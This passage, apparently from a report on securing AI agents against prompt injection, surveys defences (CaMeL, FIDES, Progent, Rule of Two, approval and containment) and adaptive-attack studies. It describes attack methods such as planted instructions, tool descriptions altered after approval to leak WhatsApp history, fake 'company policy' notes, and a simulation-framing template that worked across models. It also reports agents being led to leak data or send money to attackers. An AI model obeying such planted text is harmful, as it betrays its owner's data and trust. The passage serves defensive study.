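He called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it makes agents more complicated to build, and because one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would defeat it. Two years later, Google DeepMind researchers identified another flaw, which is that an attacker can change a value the plan uses without changing the plan itself. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send Bob a document at the address given in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and if an attacker has planted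 an instruction in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model can't see the address, so it would send the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL, step by step

In response, those researchers built CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which adds labels on data to Willison's two-model design. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant access. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that they record where each value came from and who may read it.

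In one of Willison's examples, the owner asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder. The program already contains the reminder's subject and wording.
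2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text with its source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address, and labels it as coming from the email.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter gives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels to a policy, which is a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". The subject and wording came from the owner, but the address came from outside text. The policy therefore allows the message only if the address is on a list that the owner trusts. Otherwise the agent can ask the owner to approve it.

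Suppose the email also contains an instruction to find a login code and forward it. The privileged model never reads this instruction. The quarantined model might try to obey it, but it cannot search the inbox, and the program has no step that does so. The attacker can still change the address, which the final check is meant to catch.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this kind of system mathematically and proves a property called noninterference, which means that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the system labels as trusted. The proof covers every possible wording of an attack, which testing cannot do, but it depends on the labels being right to begin with.

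Narisetty and colleagues report the CaMeL researchers' own results on AgentDojo. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within the system's threat model. CaMeL is designed to prevent unintended actions and data leaks, but it does not guarantee that a summary of an attacker's email will be accurate.

Companies already use sandboxes, which restrict the files and network connections available to a program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox permits any outgoing email, a manipulated agent can still put private data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL's labels allow it to check where the message's contents and address came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as reflection, which lets a program inspect and change itself as it runs, make plans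 difficult to analyse in advance. It recommends a language designed for security, which would also bring the interpreter closer to Anderson's third requirement.

Developers are also connecting agents to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines systems in which an injection stored in a database can spread from one agent to another, so a design that protects a single agent may not be enough.

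### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan before the agent reads anything. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, plans one step at a time, so it suits tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds.

FIDES keeps a label for the conversation so far. If a tool returns data that would make this label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can read everything else directly, so it might see an email's date but not its body. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code applies two main rules, with some variations for particular tools: only trusted data may lead to a consequential action, and information may go only to people allowed to read it.

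Suppose the owner asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model's next step depends on whether there is a request, but the emails are untrusted. FIDES can have a quarantined model output only "true" or "false", which is too short to contain an instruction, and show that answer to the planning model. If the answer is "true", the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the calendar tool receives them without the planning model reading them. A stranger can still get a false meeting into the calendar, but can't use the email to make the agent do something else.

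Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With the policy checks off, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks were enough to stop these attacks, and the variables mainly let the agent do more while obeying the rules. Without an attack, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks with the checks on, averaged across the four suites, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them.

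The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES leaves out three that AgentDojo's automatic scoring marked as successful. The researchers excluded these after inspecting them; some were harmless messages that the policy allowed. More importantly, the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The test therefore shows that the rules work when the right fields are labelled, but the owner of a real system must label them without a list of future attacks.

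### Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) fits between an existing agent and its tools, so developers don't have to rebuild the agent, as they do to use CaMeL or FIDES. Anderson's panel thought that security added to a finished system had little chance of success. But Shi, He and colleagues argue that tool calls are a natural place to add security, because an agent can affect the outside world only through them, and each call has a definite name and arguments that code can check.

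A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Since few owners would write new rules for every task, a language model drafts them from the owner's request before the agent has read any outside text. The same model can propose changes to the rules as the agent gathers more information.

These changes could give an attacker a way in, so Progent checks each one with a solver, a program that settles logical questions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The solver checks whether a proposed policy P′ satisfies

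A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically adopts a new policy if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

In the developers' example, the owner asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools, which is an expansion. Once the agent has found the owner's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name, which is a restriction and takes effect automatically. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. This may lead the model to propose allowing the agent to send email, but the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse it.

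With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 39.9% of test cases without Progent and in 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the corresponding rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. In these tests, the software approved every expansion of permissions, as a deliberate worst case. The results therefore reflect how well GPT-4o writes rules, not the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. The reviewer had relatively little to do because only 6% of changes were expansions.

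Progent also works with hardened models. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate against the 70-billion-weight Meta-SecAlign model from 4.8% to 0.3%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee is only as good as the policy, that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that planted text can influence the model that updates them. Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge that Progent misses calls to tools built into the agent when it runs as a separate program, a setup that needs no changes to the agent's code. In that form it fails Anderson's first requirement, that the monitor run on every access.

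The four designs differ most in what they let the planning model read:

| Design | What the planning model reads | What ordinary code controls | Developers' security result on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model | The request and the names of variables | Which text reaches which model | None, as Willison published only a design |
| CaMeL | The request | Tool calls, using the source and permitted readers of each value | No successful injections within its threat model |
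| FIDES | The request, trusted data and any variable it opens | Tool calls, using the labels on the action and its arguments | 0 successful injections, against 152 for an ordinary agent |
| Progent | Everything, including untrusted text | Tool calls, using the tool's name and arguments | Success in 1.0% of test cases, down from 39.9% |

An injection can manipulate Progent's planning model, and the rules then have to block the resulting tool call. They won't block a call that the task already permits. CaMeL keeps injections away from the planning model, but developers have to build the agent around CaMeL.

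### Six patterns for less general agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They suggest building agents that do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns that apply it:

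| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a user's request can still contain an injection |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document of their own misclassified |
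| Dual model | Willison's design | Falsify a value, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Change text that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its answer | Influence the action that the model chose from the request |

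Map-reduce is useful when an agent has to search a folder for this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In a simple design, instructions hidden in one malicious file could make the agent send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is one of the invoices. A malicious file can then at most be mistaken for an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by submitting a fake one.

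Context minimisation is a defence against malicious users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include an instruction to offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the request, including the discount instruction, before the model writes its answer from the search results.

The patterns protect an agent by limiting what it can be asked to do, so the right pattern depends on the agent's job. A customer service bot that answers the same few questions loses little by choosing from a fixed list. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the planning, dual-model and code patterns. Suppose the assistant is asked to send today's schedule to its owner's boss and plans its actions before reading the calendar. A planted calendar entry then cannot add a recipient or another action,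 but it can still change the schedule that the boss receives.

### Simplex, the equivalent for physical machines

Long before language models, engineers of physical machines were limiting controllers they couldn't verify. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally operates the machine. Engineers add a simpler, verified safety controller and a decision module that switches between the two. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. Some aircraft have a similar system that stops them flying into the ground. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

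The decision module only has to determine whether the safety controller could still keep the machine safe, not whether the complex controller is driving well. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller could keep the machine safe from there. The module has to switch controllers while the machine is still in a recoverable state, allowing for the time heavy machines take to respond.

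Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.1 s to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s². With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 35.3 m

The monitor must therefore intervene while the obstacle is still at least 35.3 m away. If it intervenes only at 30 m, the car travels 2 m before the brakes respond and has 28 m left to stop in. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 28) = 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h.

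The module also needs a margin because it checks at intervals. If it runs every 0.1 s, the car covers 2 m between checks. At a distance of 37 m the car could still stop in time, but by the next check it would be 35 m away and too close to stop. The module should therefore switch as soon as the distance falls below 37.3 m, or slightly earlier if the complex controller could accelerate between checks.

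The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these numbers. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 52 m, and a monitor set for a dry road will intervene almost 17 m too late. A monitor always set for a wet road will brake unnecessarily on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for switching rules that engineers calculate in advance. These rules take little computation to check, but they depend on accurate assumptions and can be overcautious.

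Other designs do more of the calculation while the machine is moving. The system in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* calculates everywhere the car and other vehicles could be in the near future, and switches to the safety controller if those areas overlap. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of verifying the safety controller beforehand. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

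The original Simplex design was meant to handle faulty software, not attackers. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the machine is guaranteed to stay safe only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. If both share a processor with the complex controller, an attacker who takes over that processor could stop them. *S3A* (2012) therefore uses a version in which the safety controller and decision module have their own chip, to defend against malware in the complex controller.

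With that separation, the stopping-distance rule could also protect against some attacks that use no malware, such as the printed signs that made GPT-4o drive a robot car towards another vehicle. Such signs wouldn't affect the monitor, because it measures distance and doesn't read text. It would still be vulnerable to spoofed lidar readings. If an attacker makes an obstacle 30 m away appear 60 m away, the monitor will apply its rule correctly to the false distance and leave the complex controller in charge.

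## Restricting autonomy and preparing for compromise

Signed code, sensor checks, trained models and action policies all fail against some attacks. An owner can't know in advance which attacks will get through, or how often, because that depends partly on how hard attackers try. But the owner decides what the system can reach, which limits the damage a successful attack can do. On this view, the first decisions are how much authority to give the system and how to recover after someone misuses it.

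Suppose an agent can pay up to $200 in bills a day, and its owner checks the account once a week. An attacker who takes complete control of the agent can steal at most $1,400 before the owner notices. Checking every day reduces that to $200. If the bank enforces the limit, these figures hold whether the attacker got in through a planted email, a poisoned model or a previously unknown flaw. The spending limit and regular checks also limit losses from the agent's own mistakes.

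Other losses happen all at once. An agent can send a confidential file to a stranger in a second, and a weekly check can't undo the disclosure. Whether someone can undo an action therefore matters as much as how much authority it requires.

### Advice from six security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* appeared in May 2026. Five other agencies co-wrote it: two from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice, not law, and mainly concerns agents built on language models. It divides their risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario:

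| Risk category | Example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool it uses can then approve payments. |
| Design and configuration | A customer support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so a component that an attacker compromises later can still use them. |
| Behaviour | Someone asks an agent that installs security updates to delete the firewall logs as well, and it does. |
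| Structural | One agent picks a malicious tool, whose instructions spread to other agents that trust it. |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs don't show which one caused it. |

The agencies' main recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent. Organisations that do use agents should give them little autonomy at first, extend it gradually, and be ready to withdraw it after failures.

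Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and appear in a register that links it to a role. Other systems should refuse unregistered agents. An agent's permissions should cover only its current task, and a central service should check them at every request. The purchasing example shows why identity matters, since the attacker's payments go through under a trusted agent's name and so look normal in the logs.

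The agencies also recommend overlapping layers of defence, including input filters, adversarial training and separate agents for separate functions. Until methods of testing agents improve, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

Taken literally, this advice would rule out many of the agents that companies now sell. A typical inbox contains password resets, medical appointments and contracts, so an agent that reads it is hardly doing a non-sensitive task. The guidance recommends caution because tests and standards are immature, but it does not measure how much each precaution reduces risk. Owners who find the low-risk rule too strict need some other way to decide which access to remove.

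### The lethal trifecta

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The attacker can use the content to instruct the agent to send them the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, however easily an attacker can manipulate the model.

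Willison wrote mainly for people who connect tools from different suppliers to one agent. Each supplier may have secured its own product, but the combination can still be dangerous, and no supplier is responsible for it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. It borrows its name from a 2019 rule for programmers of the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes: code should combine at most two of untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

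- A: it can process untrusted input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check.

An email agent that reads the whole inbox and sends messages freely has all three properties. The table shows how its owner could remove each one, using Meta's own suggestions, and what the agent would no longer be able to do:

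| Property removed | How | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders. | It can't summarise or answer messages from new customers, recruiters or anyone else the owner hasn't listed. |
| B, private data and sensitive systems | The agent works in a test environment without the real inbox. | It can't look up earlier messages or manage the owner's mail, which was its purpose. |
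| C, external communication and changes | The agent sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. | It can't answer strangers by itself. |

Restricting senders also fails to stop an attacker who has taken over a friend's email account and writes from a trusted address. For most owners, restricting what the agent can send is probably the smallest sacrifice, since it can still read everything and prepare replies. Willison (2026) also considers the outward channel the easiest of the three to remove. In June 2026 OpenAI added this option to ChatGPT as Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was not meant for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

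Outward channels are easy to overlook. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside websites. Loading the images when the user opened the message could leak private data. A rule that the agent may write only to its owner therefore doesn't remove property C unless the mail program also blocks such images.

The Rule of Two applies to a session, so an agent can change which two properties it has. For example, it might research a company on the web without access to the inbox, then switch off outside communication for the rest of the session before opening the inbox. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, those notes must also count as untrusted input, even when it reads only trusted mail.

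### Harm with only two properties

Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison (2025) praised it in *New prompt injection papers* but objected that Meta's diagram marked every combination of two properties as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data, for example by deleting a shared calendar.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

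The reply answers the calendar example, since a calendar that someone would miss is a sensitive system. But it makes the rule harder to apply, because the owner can't just count features and has to decide which of the agent's tools could do serious damage, much as the six agencies ask.

The combination of access to strangers' emails and private data is also risky. An agent with only this pair of permissions can't send or change anything, but it can still give its owner a false summary. If the summary contains false new bank details for a supplier, the owner may send the money to the attacker. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's answers, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

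### Human approval

Meta's rule and the six agencies both rely on human approval for risky actions. Before the agent uses a tool, the software pauses, shows the owner the proposed command and waits for a yes or no. The check works only if the owner reads the request, understands it and sees everything the agent is about to do.

Most requests for permission are harmless, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most requests probably deserve approval. But many users evidently want to stop being asked, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and nearly half of active command-line users have given the agent standing permission for some commands.

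Anthropic also measured how often people miss dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. During each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

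The study then ran the same commands in auto mode, in which a program called a classifier allows or blocks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so a tired human reviewer checking those commands would have blocked almost nothing more.

Anthropic ran this study to justify making auto mode the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command would not have destroyed anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than at work. This does not easily explain the decline over a session, because they had as little to lose at the start as at the end. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims about it and notes that 11% of the dangerous commands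 still got past it.

Human approval may work better when agents ask for it less often. When Anthropic's agent presents whole plans, users reject 39% of them. They may be objecting to a plan's quality rather than to any danger, but they seem to be reading the plans. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want approval for high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. They add that the system's designers or operators must decide which actions these are, because an agent that chooses when to ask could fail to do so.

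Continuous supervision is another possibility. In October 2025 OpenAI said its Atlas browser had a Watch Mode, which would pause the agent on sensitive websites whenever the user switched to another tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank, and the agent kept working on both sites.

### The tool that changed after approval

An attentive owner can also approve something harmless that later becomes malicious. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool has a written description of what it does and how to use it. The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools, including those it never uses.

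Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent with two sets of tools. One was a genuine connection to the owner's WhatsApp account, and the other came from a server that the researchers controlled and appeared to offer a random fact of the day. The attack went as follows:

1. The owner looked at the harmless description and approved the tool.
2. The next time the server started, it supplied a different description, which contained instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages. The software didn't tell the owner that anything had changed.
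3. When the owner later asked the agent to send a message, the agent followed those instructions and sent it to the researchers' number, along with the owner's chat history.

The attack did not require the agent to run the malicious tool, so isolating that tool's code would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent was using the owner's genuine account.

The owner still had to approve the outgoing message, but the approval window showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the start of the text, which looked like a short greeting. Anyone who didn't scroll sideways would have approved the theft without seeing it.

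Invariant Labs calls a change to a tool's description after the owner has approved it a "rug pull". Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) recommends pinning tools to the approved version. The software stores a hash of the approved description and, if the current description no longer matches, blocks the tool until the owner has reviewed it again. Approval windows should also show the complete command.

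Pinning wouldn't reveal instructions that were in the description from the beginning and that the owner overlooked. Nor would it have stopped the researchers' second attack, which needed no malicious tool. They sent the owner a WhatsApp message containing a planted instruction, and the agent leaked the owner's contacts. These were demonstrations on a few products, without a measured success rate, and the products may have changed since. But the weakness exists however often the attack works, because an approval applies only to what the owner saw, and the software has to make sure that the same thing runs.

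### Containing an attack

Agents prove their identity to other services with credentials, such as passwords or digital tokens. If an email agent's token works for a year, anyone who steals it can read the mailbox for up to a year. If the token expires after ten minutes and permits only reading, a thief has less than ten minutes and can't send anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a task is complete. For important actions, they recommend additional credentials issued only at the moment of use.

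Short-lived credentials do less against prompt injection than against token theft, because the agent already holds a valid token and uses it on the attacker's behalf. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is permitted to take there. A separate action policy has to specify those permissions.

Isolation limits what the agent can reach from the computer it runs on. A coding agent can work inside a container or virtual machine that has a copy of one project, no personal files or passwords, and network access only to a few necessary sites. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that this takes regular work, because someone has to configure the isolation for each new capability. If the agent needs access to a paid service, Willison suggests a test account with a strict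 spending limit, so stolen credentials are worth little.

To find out what an attacker did, the owner needs a log of what the agent read, which tools it used and how its permissions changed. The agent must not be able to edit this log, or an attacker could make the agent erase the evidence. The six agencies therefore want logs stored where agents can't write to them directly, and they want a person to review any request to delete records before it is carried out. They also admit that logs of long tasks can be huge and repetitive, and that agents may act faster than people can monitor them.

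With these measures in place, the owner of an email agent could respond to a successful prompt injection in this order:

1. Stop the agent and cancel its credentials. The owner's own login keeps working, because the agent has a separate identity.
2. Save the logs and the agent's notes as evidence.
3. Find the email that contained the instruction, and list everything the agent did after reading it.
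4. Undo those actions where possible, change any passwords that the agent may have revealed, and warn people who received messages from it.
5. Restore the notes to a version from before the attack, in case the agent copied the instruction into them.
6. Restart the agent with fewer permissions.

The fourth step is much easier if the system was designed for it. The system can move deleted messages to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, and the mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes before sending them. Both measures are a little less efficient for the owner, but they allow time to reverse actions that would otherwise be permanent.

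Organisations should rehearse their response to an attack, because a safety measure can obstruct it. Willison (2026) reported a case in August 2026 in which Anthropic's auto mode allowed a malicious program to start. The agent then noticed the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Responders need a way to shut systems down that doesn't go through the agent or its usual checks.

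### Geofences, safe stops and return-to-home

A crashed drone can't be restored from a backup, so its designers plan in advance what it should do when something goes wrong. A geofence is a boundary stored in the flight software, which regularly checks the drone's position against it and makes the drone stop or turn back before crossing. Return-to-home makes the drone fly back to its take-off point, usually when it loses its radio link or its battery is low. The equivalent for a driverless car is a safe stop, preferably at the side of the road but otherwise in its lane.

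These measures work well against an attacker who takes over the route planner or sends false commands, provided they run on hardware that the attacker can't change. They work less well against spoofed satellite signals. The delivery drone that spoofing pushed 200 m west of its route could cross a geofence while its software calculated that it was still inside. If the operator notices something odd and orders the drone home, it will try to land 200 m west of its take-off point. The attacker can choose a different landing place by changing the false position during the flight.

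A margin between the geofence and the real danger zone gives temporary protection. The slow attack described earlier, which stayed below the detector's alarm level, moved the drone's estimated position by 24 m a minute. A geofence set 100 m short of the danger zone would give the operator about four minutes to notice the attack from other evidence.

A fallback should therefore rely on different information from the system that has failed. LD³, the defence against satellite spoofing in cars, does this by using lane markings to guide a stop. A drone can ignore its satellite receiver and calculate its movement from its own acceleration, but small errors grow quickly. If the sensor has a constant error e, then after t seconds the calculated position is wrong by

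½ × e × t²

An acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² puts the drone's position estimate off by 2.5 m after 10 seconds, 90 m after a minute and more than 2 km after five minutes. The drone could hold its place long enough to land, but it couldn't find its way home without a camera or some other reference.

An immediate landing requires the least information. The drone needs its height, which it can measure by air pressure or with a downward-facing sensor, but not its position on the map. The helicopter drone at White Sands would have needed one of these height measurements, because the researchers had falsified its height through the satellite signals. A car can likewise stop in its lane with less information than it needs to reach the side of the road.

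A drone that lands immediately may come down on a motorway, and a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. These responses also make disruption easy, since an attacker who jams the signals can force every passing drone to land. Drone operators can reduce the danger by choosing routes over fields or water, where an unplanned landing is unlikely to hurt anyone.

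## Can malicious input be recognised when the attacker adapts?

How much authority an owner can safely give an agent depends partly on how well the agent recognises planted instructions. Language model developers say that training and filters have made successful attacks rare and difficult. Critics reply that much of the evidence comes from attackers who did not adapt to the defence, and that those who do usually succeed.

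Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards around the model cut the success rate of the attacks it encountered from 8.0% to 1.4%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the later Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and the result applies only to attackers like the one in the test.

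### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The critics' best-known evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which reports attacks on twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the dispute isn't simply between developers and outsiders.

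Five of the ten defences were spotlighting, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Prompt Guard and DataSentinel. Three more, Protect AI, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, were filters. The other two were prompt sandwiching and MELON. Prompt sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the owner's request. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the call as caused by the retrieved text.

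In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed wording, scored the system's response and revised the most promising versions. In the AgentDojo tests, a language model did the revising and could query the defended agent up to 800 times. For some other defences, the researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, which attracted more than 500 people.

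The table gives results for 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, where Meta-SecAlign was itself the model. Attack success is the share of scenarios in which an attack achieved its goal. The median covers only scenarios in which the search found a successful attack.

| Defence | Success of a static attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
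|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

MELON and PIGuard had perfect scores against the static attack, but the search succeeded against both in most scenarios. In separate tests, the trained attacker beat StruQ and DataSentinel every time. Some defences slowed the search. PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, but 46 is still few, and the agent completed only about half as many of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place.

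Many of the successful texts contained nothing that looked like an attack. A typical one was an office note saying that a new company policy required the assistant to complete an extra step before doing what the owner wanted. If the policy were real, a good assistant would comply. A filter that reads only the note can't determine whether the policy is real, because that depends on facts about the company that aren't in the text. Blocking every such note would also block genuine ones.

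MELON's weakness is instead that it relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run. An attacker who does know can write an instruction that applies only when the agent is doing the owner's real task. With this knowledge, the attack succeeded in 95% of scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B, up from 76%.

People were better attackers than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

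These attackers had generous conditions, as they could try hundreds of versions and their search used the filters' confidence scores as feedback. Nasr and colleagues did not restrict computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the computation required. Some models also resisted the attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, and in about half when spotlighting or PIGuard protected it.

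The study undermines confidence in low scores on static tests, but its results also apply less to newer training methods than the headline figures suggest. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the trained defences to training on fixed or weak attacks. They note that in image recognition, real resistance came from training that searches for new attacks while the model is learning. OpenAI's self-play with GPT-Red is training of this kind.

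### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a larger competition against 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

Participants controlled one piece of text, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. They could read the whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios they also had to keep the attack out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the agent was checking for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An owner who read only the summary would have had no reason to look further.

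Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted instructions in 8.5% of attempts, the highest rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5%, the lowest. But the participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For an owner whose attacker can keep trying, the share of scenarios with a working attack matters more than the success rate per attempt.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of the competition's successful attacks on the other models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of those collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test made from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

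One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that the models share a weakness, perhaps because of how developers train them to follow instructions. General ability offered little protection. Across all the models, scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to resistance to attack, and that relationship could be due to chance.

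Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers would know less about the conversation. Gray Swan had also asked developers to switch off their outside filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. These are good reasons to expect lower rates in practice. But the bound only accounts for what the attackers knew, so a more skilled attacker could exceed it.

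### The filter that leaked nothing

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether an automated attacker could extract three secrets, including a database access code, from a chatbot's instructions through conversation. The attacker made ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro powered both the attacker and the chatbot, with its built-in safety filters off.

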